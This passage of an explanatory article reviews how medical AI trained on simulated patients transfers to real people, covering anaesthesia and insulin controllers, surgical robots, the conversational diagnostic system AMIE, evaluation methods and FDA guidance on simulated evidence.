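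Here r is the reward, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over all actions a′ available there. The constant α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets the weight of future rewards. Moore and colleagues started with α = 0.2 and used γ = 0.69. If the old estimate is −10, the BIS is 8 points off target (a reward of −8), and the best next estimate is −5, the new estimate is −10 + 0.2 × (−8 − 3.45 + 10), or about −10.3. Moore and colleagues used a faster version that also updates the estimates for earlier actions.

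Training covered 50 million simulated sessions of 83 minutes each, almost 8,000 years of anaesthesia, and took about a week of computing. Every session simulated the same 75 kg, 21-year-old man. Only k_e0 varied, by up to 25% either way, which is a narrow form of domain randomisation. In the 18 real volunteers, k_e0 had ranged from 0.08 to 0.25, well beyond the simulated range of 0.13 to 0.21.

The researchers next tested the finished controller on 1,000 simulated patients who differed in age, build and sensitivity to the drug, with random surgical disturbances and measurement noise. Then they tested it on 15 healthy volunteers with an average age of 21, at BIS targets of 40 and 60, for about half an hour each. An electric stimulus to the thigh simulated surgical pain.

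| Measure | Goal | 1,000 simulated patients | 15 volunteers, median of individual results | 15 volunteers, paper's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, as a share of the target | 7.5% or less | 3.3% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Wobble (variation around the person's typical error) | 5.0% or less | 3.3% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Root mean square error, BIS points | 5.0 or less | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Time within 5 points of the target | 80% or more | 82.4% | 76.1% | 85.5% |

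The paper's summary figures are better than the results it lists for each volunteer. According to the individual results, the controller met all four goals in simulation but only two in people, where its errors were 60 to 90% larger than in simulation. It still worked reasonably well because it responded to feedback from the measured BIS and never used the simulator's predictions, which were often wrong, too high for some volunteers and too low for others.

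Control was worse at the deeper level. The median volunteer was within 5 points of the target 67% of the time at a BIS of 40 and 89% of the time at 60. Moore and colleagues suggest that this is because extra propofol changes the BIS little at high concentrations, and because the drug stored in the tissues continues to flow back into the blood after the pump stops.

The simulator also did not model natural sleep. Of the eight volunteers whose target rose from 40 to 60, five apparently fell asleep. In one case the controller correctly stopped the drug. Ten minutes later the simulator predicted that the volunteer was almost awake, but the measured BIS was still near 40. A clinician spoke to the volunteer and shook a shoulder, and the BIS rose at once. This is a concept shift, because a low reading that meant too much propofol in training meant sleep in the volunteer. The shift did no harm here,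 and the noise and pain of surgery would normally prevent natural sleep.

Another problem was slow induction, because the reward penalised any overshoot. The controller took about 12.5 minutes to anaesthetise a volunteer, whereas anaesthetists give a large first dose and correct afterwards. Propofol can also depress breathing and blood pressure, but neither the simulated patient nor the reward included these effects, so the controller could not learn to avoid them in training. The study involved no surgical patients, and Moore and colleagues call for tests in surgery before anyone draws strong conclusions.

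### Insulin for type 1 diabetes

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas combines a glucose sensor, an insulin pump and a program that sets the dose. Its developers often start with the UVA/Padova simulator, from the University of Virginia and the University of Padova, which calculates how meals and insulin change the glucose of virtual adults, adolescents and children. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of insulin-dosing programs, but developers still needed to run human trials.

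Boris Kovatchev and colleagues at the University of Virginia ran such a trial of a neural network in 15 adults. They trained the network to copy the doses of their existing program, which forecasts glucose with a mathematical model and picks the dose with the best forecast. Moore and colleagues' controller, by contrast, learned to control the BIS by trial and error on virtual patients. When a network learns by copying, a simulator can supply the situations, but the existing program supplies the doses to copy. Errors in the simulated patients therefore matter less, provided that the situations cover those that occur in real life.

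According to two trial listings, Veeva's *Neural Net Artificial Pancreas* and MedPath's *Adaptive Motif Based Control Neural Net Insulin Delivery*, participants used the neural network and the original program in random order in a supervised hotel. They spent 18 hours on the network, and the trial was unblinded. Their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the original. UVA's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that the network needs much less computing, which could let it run on the pump itself. The trial shows that the network copied the original faithfully over less than a day of supervised use, but it is not evidence that a dosing policy learned from simulated patients works in people.

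*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a later and longer pilot study of AIDANET, a program in which an 11-kilobyte network replaces a standard algorithm. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.032 units of insulin. Six adults used AIDANET for a week of ordinary life and tried several ways of handling meals. Their glucose was in the target range 67.7% of the time when they did not announce meals to the program, and 70.5% of the time with a simplified method of dosing for meals. Their glucose averaged 161 mg/dL with AIDANET, compared with 168 mg/dL during a week with their usual commercial systems. With six people, this difference could easily be due to chance, and any real gain could come from the original algorithm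 instead of the network.

### Surgical robots

Surgeons already operate through robots, guiding the instruments by hand from a console. Researchers want to automate simple steps, such as picking up a needle, and several groups train the robot's control policy in a simulator.

The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2025) announced tests in a live animal in which a robot held back tissue, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. The robot's policy was trained by reinforcement learning in the university's simulator, SurRoL, with no further training on the real robot. The study appeared in *Science Robotics*. The announcement shows that the robot can do these tasks but gives no success rates.

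*Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (Lin, Li and Au, 2025), from the same university, gives detailed figures for a grasping policy. The policy was also trained in SurRoL, on a needle, a block and a rod. The reward was 1 for a successful grasp and −0.1 for a failure, with small penalties for wasted time and for moving too low or outside the work area.

The policy never receives the camera's colour pictures. On the real robot, one existing network estimates depth from the two endoscope images, and another outlines the gripper and the object after a person has clicked on them. A program combines the results into a small image. The simulator calculates depth and outlines directly, so it doesn't have to imitate the colour and texture of tissue. The researchers randomised what could still differ:

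- the angle of the camera (by up to 3°) and its distance (by up to 10 mm)
- the size of the object, from 75% to 125%
- the accuracy of the robot's movements
- noise and blur in the depth image, with up to 20% of each outline missing

| Test | Trials | Successful grasps |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 500 | 54% |
| Flat silicone phantom | 40 | 75% |
| Uneven silicone phantom | 40 | 65% |
| Pig stomach, needle | 20 | 65% |
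| Pig stomach, gauze | 20 | 95% |
| Pig stomach, tissue | 20 | 55% |
| Pig stomach, blood covering part of the view | 20 | 55% |

The stomach came from a dead animal. With 20 trials and a 65% success rate, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The robot did better on the flat phantom than in simulation, probably because the simulated tests included the random disturbances. Without randomisation in training, the success rate on that phantom was 27.5%. A grasp counted as successful if the gripper still held the object after rising 30 mm, so the success rates don't measure tissue damage.

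The policy's memory of recent images is empty at the start, so Lin and colleagues hold the gripper still for the first few steps. Without this pause, the policy did slightly better in simulation (62% against 54%) but much worse on the real phantom (35% against 75%), so relying on the simulator would have misled developers.

Training on real demonstrations can give higher success rates. Lin and colleagues cite a policy that lifted tissue, grasped needles and tied knots with nearly 100% success, but it needed 200 to 500 human demonstrations of each task on the real robot and extra cameras on the instruments.

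In open surgery, an assistant often holds a retractor, a hooked instrument that keeps the wound open. *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot arm to take a retractor from the surgeon's hand without shifting it. A hand-written program that knew the exact position of the simulated retractor produced 500 correct demonstrations, and a general-purpose robot model learned to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. To keep errors from accumulating, the program also interrupted successful demonstrations, moved the arm slightly off course and recorded how to recover, which added 1,000 examples.

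The researchers also kept the policy from relying on unrealistic friction. If the simulated gripper's pads had been very sticky, a badly aligned grasp might have held in simulation but slipped in reality, so they set the friction low and discarded any demonstration with an unstable grasp.

Two surgeons then defined 50 positions on an abdominal phantom, and the researchers repeated them for every version of the policy.

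| Version of the policy | Grasped, simulation | Grasped, phantom | Retraction preserved, phantom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| Without recovery examples | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Half as many grasp positions | 82% | 58% | 18% |
| Without smooth movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Without hiding the background | 88% | 22% | 12% |

The recovery examples mattered most for preserving the retraction, which requires a precise grasp. Hiding everything except the retractor in the camera images made little difference in simulation but was essential on the phantom, where the images would otherwise have included drapes and lighting absent from training. The simulator had no soft tissue, so it could not show whether a grasp kept the wound open. The policy also worked on another retractor with a similar flat shaft, with rates of 80% for grasping and 64% for preserving the retraction, but did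 worse on one with a round handle (58% and 50%).

The ultrasound robot described earlier did better, reaching the intended view in 390 of 400 trials on a phantom in *Task-Relevant Feature-Dynamics Fidelity Enables Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Ultrasound Scanning*. However, a phantom does not breathe, and none of these robot studies involved a patient.

### Simulated consultations

A simulated patient can also be a language model that answers a doctor's questions. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms in a text chat and suggests diagnoses. Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, trained it on questions from medical exams, summaries of medical records and 89,027 transcripts of real visits. They added simulated consultations because the real ones covered too few diseases and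 were full of slang, interruptions and unfinished sentences.

AMIE plays every part in these consultations, a method known as self-play:

1. For a given disease, it writes a description of an imaginary patient, based on passages from a web search.
2. One copy plays the patient and another the doctor, who has no information about the patient in advance. A third decides when the conversation is over.
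3. A fourth copy, the critic, has the correct diagnosis and comments on the doctor's questions, manners and conclusions. The doctor then tries again with these comments. This is the inner loop.
4. The researchers fine-tune AMIE on the improved conversations, and the new version starts again at step 1. This is the outer loop.

Each round of the outer loop produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 diseases. The method has a weakness similar to the inverse crime, because the same model generates the patient, plays the patient and asks the questions. So a symptom that AMIE doesn't associate with a disease is unlikely to come up. The simulated patient was also instructed to answer honestly. The simulated consultations averaged 21 turns, compared with 150 in the transcripts of real visits, although speech contains more short turns than a text chat.

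#### Actors and patients

Tu and colleagues first tested AMIE on trained actors who played patients from 149 written cases. Each actor had a text chat with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order, without being told which was which. AMIE made more accurate diagnoses. Specialist doctors rated it higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors on 24 of 26. The primary care doctors were not used to consulting by text chat, which probably lowered their scores. Because AMIE had also trained on real conversations, the comparison does not show how much the simulated ones contributed to its performance.

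*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE on 100 real patients who had urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with it up to five days before the visit while a doctor watched, ready to step in. No doctor had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. Eight weeks later, the researchers compared AMIE's list of possible diagnoses with the final diagnosis in the patient's record. The final diagnosis was on the list in 90% of cases and among the first three in 75%. Raters who did not know the source found no significant difference in overall quality between AMIE's diagnoses and the clinic staff's, but rated the staff's treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective.

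This study is the best evidence so far that AMIE can talk to real patients, but it does not test transfer from simulated training. The later AMIE runs on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, without any medical fine-tuning, and its developers used simulated patients only to refine its instructions. The clinic's staff received AMIE's list before the visit, which may have influenced the final diagnosis and raised its agreement with the list. The patients were also a selected group who spoke English, had a single complaint, used a computer and were not seeking help for mental health.

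#### Simulated users against real people

A randomised study of ordinary chatbots had a much less favourable result. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used any source they liked. The participants were volunteers imagining an illness, not patients.

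The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants who used the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. When the researchers had a language model play the user instead, these simulated users named a relevant condition in about 61% of cases, so testing with them would have greatly overestimated how well people do.

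One reason is that language models don't converse the way people do. *Real or Robotic* (2024) compared real users' messages to chatbots with imitations written by openly available models. The imitations matched the real messages more closely in meaning than in grammar and style, and the models tended to continue conversations that a person would have ended. A chatbot that needs 15 questions to reach a diagnosis may therefore do well with simulated users even though many real people would stop answering sooner.

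The results of Bean and colleagues are compatible with those for AMIE. AMIE is instructed to lead the conversation and check its understanding, whereas an ordinary chatbot often lets the user decide what to mention. AMIE's patients also had real symptoms to describe. Bean and colleagues tested chatbots from 2024, and current models may ask better questions.

Newer simulators include patients who are harder to interview. *MedDialBench* (2026) tests how well language models diagnose simulated patients whose behaviour can be made more or less difficult. It cites PatientSim (2025), which gives simulated patients varied personalities and draws on real clinical data. Varying patients' behaviour resembles domain randomisation, which varies properties such as image brightness. It may make chatbots more robust, but developers still have to test the same chatbot with both simulated and real people,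 as Bean and colleagues did, to find out whether the simulated results predict how real patients will fare.

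## How to test whether a model has transferred

Developers can test a model on many kinds of data, from new examples made by its training simulator to patients in daily care. The table lists these tests from weakest to strongest.

| Test data | Errors it can reveal | Errors it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New data from the training simulator | Too little training, memorised examples, signals with several possible causes | Any mistake in the simulator |
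| Data from another simulator | Reliance on one simulator's settings or numerical shortcuts | Effects that both simulators omit |
| Phantoms | Mistakes about the device, such as its noise and blur | Mistakes about living tissue, disease and differences between people |
| Cadavers | Mistakes about real anatomy | Effects of breathing, blood flow and movement |
| Stored patient data, one site | Mistakes about living patients and real disease | Failure on other scanners, populations and labelling habits |
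| Stored patient data, many sites | Reliance on one hospital's machines and patients | Changes since the data were collected, and the way staff use the answers |
| Prospective use (new patients as they arrive) | Failure on unselected patients and in the daily routine | Rare harms, unless the study is very large |

Testing on a second simulator helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Phantoms also have limits. The Radiological Society of North America notes that each one tests only certain properties of a device and can't reproduce the variety of shape, size and tissue in patients.

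Phantoms are still needed alongside stronger tests, because the true answer is often unknown in a patient. Many spectroscopy studies therefore compare a network's estimates in living brains with LCModel's. But LCModel had larger GABA errors than any of the networks in the phantom tests described earlier, so agreement with it does not show that a network is accurate. *The Sim-to-Real Gap in MRS Quantification* recommends testing on phantoms before any use in people.

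Stored data also leave out whatever the hospital did not keep, such as badly positioned X-rays. Prospective studies can include these cases, and can begin with the model running silently, so that its answers don't affect care. But they are often too small to detect rare harms. If nothing goes wrong in n patients, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/n. In the Boston study of AMIE, no doctor had to stop any of 100 conversations, so the true rate of such stops could be up to about 3%.

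### Designing the comparison

A Dice score of 0.80 after training on simulated data means little unless researchers know how the same network scores after training on real data. They need to train the network on simulated data, on real data and on a mixture, then test all three versions on the same real patients. These patients' data should not have been used to train the networks, tune the simulator or choose between versions. Researchers should also test an existing method that needs no training, because a trained network can do worse.

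The size of each training set matters too. Matching the sizes shows whether a simulated example is as useful as a real one, while using all the available data shows what a developer should do in practice. Peng and colleagues did both with a network that estimated a person's age group from ultrasound images of the carotid artery. Training on real images gave an average AUROC of 0.719. Replacing 240 real images with generated ones gave 0.729, effectively the same. Adding generated images to the full real set gave 0.747 with the best of several mixtures. That figure is probably slightly optimistic, because they picked the mixture by its result.

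Researchers should also split the data by patient, not by image. *Deep learning models to predict mammographic density* randomly divided 107,619 mammograms from 32,441 women, keeping all of each woman's images in the same set. The study also simulated low-dose copies of the images. Splitting by image could have put a woman's normal-dose mammogram and its label in the training set and the low-dose copy in the test set. Likewise, researchers should not use test patients' scans to simulate or generate training images.

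Counting images instead of patients also makes results look too certain. If a test set has m images from each patient, and images of the same patient have a correlation of ρ, then

effective number of images = total images / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If a test set has 100 slices from each of 10 patients, and the correlation between slices from the same patient is 0.5, the 1,000 slices carry about as much information as 20 independent images. One way to account for this is the patient-level bootstrap, which draws patients at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original set, and then recalculates the score. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the scores gives the margin of error. *Downstream evaluation of synthetic AI-generated T1-weighted contrast-enhanced MR images* uses 10,000 rounds to compare generated and real brain scans.

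An average can hide failures. A network that scores 0.90 on each of 100 patients has the same mean Dice score as one that scores about 0.95 on 95 patients and 0.05 on the other five, where it misses the organ almost completely. Studies should therefore report the spread, the worst cases and the results for each patient group.

#### Reference labels and familiar test images

Automatic reference outlines can favour a network trained on similar outlines, as may have happened with SynthSeg. The effect can be large for small structures. Suppose a structure is a cube 10 voxels wide, and the software draws every side one voxel too far out. The outlined cube is then 12 voxels wide and has a volume of 1,728 voxels instead of 1,000. Against this outline, a network that copies the mistake gets a Dice score of 1.00, while a network that finds the true boundary gets only 0.73. An expert who doesn't know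 which network drew which outline should label at least part of the test set by hand.

To avoid the contamination described earlier, the test images should be private or newer than any generator that supplied training data.

### Why looking real is a poor guide

Of the 160 studies that Folguera-Profitós and colleagues reviewed, 101 reported an automatic image-quality score and 50 reported the judgement of human readers. Neither measure shows how well a network trained on the images will work.

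The result of a "real or fake" test depends on how the researchers present the images. In *High-resolution synthesis of high-density breast mammograms* (2022), two radiologists and a surgeon judged real mammograms and 90 made with CycleGAN. The researchers shrank the images to at most 532 pixels in height because larger versions would have shown checkerboard patterns and a lack of sharpness. This was reasonable for judging the anatomy, but a network that trains on larger versions also trains on the flaws hidden from the readers.

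Automatic scores have a different weakness. FID, the realism score introduced earlier, summarises each collection of images by the averages and spreads of many features. For a single feature, the formula is

FID = (real mean − generated mean)² + (real spread − generated spread)²

If a single image feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images, and 10.5 and 2.5 in generated ones, the Fréchet inception distance (FID) is 0.5. A generator that copies its training images would score close to zero, the best possible score, even though its images add no new patients.

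In *Metrics that Matter*, Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025) compared about 20 quality scores for brain scans with how well an existing network outlined tumours or blood vessels in them. They altered real scans in controlled ways, and a second network estimated the Dice score of each outline.

| Change to the scans | Estimated Dice, unaltered | Estimated Dice, strongest change | Response of FID |
|---|---|---|---|
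| Blurred tumour edges | 0.948 | 0.845 | Almost none |
| Gaussian noise | 0.907 | 0.799 | Strong |
| Rician noise (the kind found in MRI) | 0.907 | 0.451 | Strong |

Nearly all the scores failed to detect the blurred edges, probably because a tumour's edge occupies a small part of the image. FID responded to both kinds of noise but gave little indication that one was far more damaging than the other. The scores also looked misleadingly good when Deo and colleagues replaced some test images with copies of training images.

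The study is limited because its Dice scores are a network's estimates, and because the researchers ran an already trained network on the altered images instead of training a new one on them. An image that a trained network handles badly may still be useful for training, as SynthSeg's unrealistic images were.

Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have proposed judging simulated images on seven criteria instead of one. Kahaki, Webber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fidelity*, present software that measures five of them:

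- congruence, or how closely the simulated images match real ones overall
- coverage, or how much of the variety in real images they include
- constraint, or how often they break rules such as limits on the shape of a cell
- completeness, or how much of the expected patient information comes with them
- consistency, or whether that information is equally complete for all patient groups

Developers assess the other two, clear documentation (comprehension) and compliance with regulations, themselves.

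Kahaki and colleagues applied the software to two sets of 1,000 simulated head CT scans, one with contrast dye and one without, and to about 1,800 real scans with dye. All the simulated scans were variations of a single digital head. In a plot of image features, they formed a tight cluster inside the much wider area covered by the real scans. For average brightness, even the simulated set with dye had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.96 from the real scans, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The comparison is useful because it reveals a lack of variety that nobody would notice by looking at one realistic scan. But the researchers are still studying whether their measures predict how well a trained network performs.

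### Calibration and decision curves

The AUROC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients, so it can't show whether the risks are right. Suppose two models estimate the risk of pneumonia for the same patients. If model A's risks are correct and model B doubles each of them, both models have the same AUROC.

| Patients | Patients with pneumonia | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
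|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40% | 80% |
| 400 | 48 | 12% | 24% |
| 500 | 10 | 2% | 4% |

The two models rank the patients identically, so both have an AUROC of 0.78. A calibration plot compares the estimated risk with the share of patients who turn out to be ill. Model A's points lie on the diagonal, while Model B's lie below it because only 12% of the patients it assigns a 24% risk have pneumonia.

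Decision-curve analysis measures how much this matters. Suppose a doctor orders a CT scan for every patient with a risk of at least 20%. This threshold implies that finding one ill patient is worth up to four unnecessary scans. For a threshold t and n patients,

net benefit = (ill patients scanned / n) − (healthy patients scanned / n) × t / (1 − t)

- Model A sends 100 patients for a scan, 40 of them ill. Its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.060 × 0.25 = 0.025.
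- Model B sends 500 patients, 88 of them ill. Its net benefit is 0.088 − 0.412 × 0.25 = −0.015.
- Scanning nobody has a net benefit of 0, and scanning everybody has one of −0.128.

At this threshold, using model B is worse than scanning nobody. At a threshold of 10%, both models select the same 500 patients and each have a net benefit of 0.042. A decision curve plots the net benefit at every threshold, so doctors can look up the thresholds they would use.

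Peng and colleagues found that models with similar AUROCs differed in how accurately they estimated risk. For pneumonia and kidney stones, classifiers trained on generated images estimated risk more accurately than those trained on real images. In other tasks, classifiers trained only on generated images generally overestimated risk.

One common cause of inflated risks is prior shift, when the training set contains far more disease than the hospital sees. A developer can correct for it without retraining:

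corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of disease in the hospital / odds of disease in training)

In the earlier example of prior shift, half the training scans showed disease but only 5% of the hospital's patients had it. Multiplying the predicted odds by 0.053 turns a risk of 90% (odds of 9) into the correct 32% (odds of about 0.47). Correcting other errors in the predicted risks requires labelled patients from the hospital.

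### Testing on virtual patients

Simulators can also supply the test patients. In a virtual imaging trial, a computer simulates the anatomy, the scanner and often the person who reads the images. The best-known example, the FDA's VICTRE trial, compared flat breast X-rays with three-dimensional ones, using 2,986 digital breasts and a program that searched the images for lesions. The three-dimensional images gave better detection, as they had in an earlier trial with real women. Simulation suits this kind of comparison because an error that affects both devices equally cancels out.

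The FDA used the same simulation software to make M-SYNTH, a set of 45,000 simulated mammograms for training and comparing AI programs. According to the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices*, it contains 300 images for every combination of breast density, lesion size, lesion density and radiation dose, with doses as low as 20% of the recommended level. Developers can use it to test how a program's accuracy changes with dose, an experiment that would be hard to justify in women.

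Networks trained on M-SYNTH found large, dense lesions more easily than small, faint ones, and generally did worst in dense breasts, as expected from clinical practice. A network trained on real mammograms had lower scores overall but showed similar trends. The simulated images are thus better for comparing conditions than for predicting a program's accuracy in a hospital. But comparisons between breast densities also include the effect of size, because the dense breasts are the smallest, at 3.5 cm thick when compressed versus 6 cm for fatty ones. The set also has no clusters of calcium deposits, an important sign of cancer, so it can't be used to test whether a network detects them.

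A more ambitious goal is to predict a program's accuracy in a particular population. *Towards Virtual Clinical Trials of Radiology AI with Conditional Generative Modeling* (2025) proposes generating full-body CT scans of people with the same mix of characteristics as that population. This works if the program's errors on the generated scans are distributed like its errors on real ones. Researchers need real labelled scans to check this, and success with one program and one population does not guarantee success with others.

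Healthcare in Europe's *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (2026) describes a method published that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The method combines statistics with computational topology, which describes shapes by features such as their connected pieces and holes. Yulia Gel of Virginia Tech and colleagues used it to compare simulated mammograms with real patient data across different radiation doses. They want trials with simulated data to reach the same conclusions as trials with people. The announcement gives no figures for how often the method detects unsuitable images. The team is discussing with the FDA how to adapt the method for reviewing devices before and after they reach the market.

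### What regulators ask for

MedCity News points to an FDA guidance document, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, as the framework for simulated evidence. Under this guidance, a manufacturer states the question the simulation should answer and how the answer will be used, then judges how much the decision depends on the simulation and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk requires stronger evidence that the simulation is correct, such as comparisons with laboratory or clinical measurements. The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, so it suits a simulator like VICTRE's but was not written for diffusion models.

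The rules for simulated training data are less settled. The FDA's *Addressing the Limitations of Medical Data in AI* describes research into the possibilities and limits of adding simulated data to patient data. The Duke-Margolis policy brief *Synthetic Data Generation Using Generative AI to Support Biomedical Innovation* (2025) reported that regulators around the world were still exploring the subject and that developers needed practical guidance. It recommends describing simulated data by the specific use they are fit for. Kahaki and colleagues, whose views are not official FDA policy, similarly doubt that one pass mark could suit every type of image and every use.

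Developers can't treat the FDA's simulated datasets as pre-approved evidence either. The FDA's *Regulatory Science Tools Catalog* warns that the agency has not evaluated whether its tools suit any specific use. The FDA also says that M-SYNTH images "cannot fully replace real patient data" when developers evaluate mammography programs.
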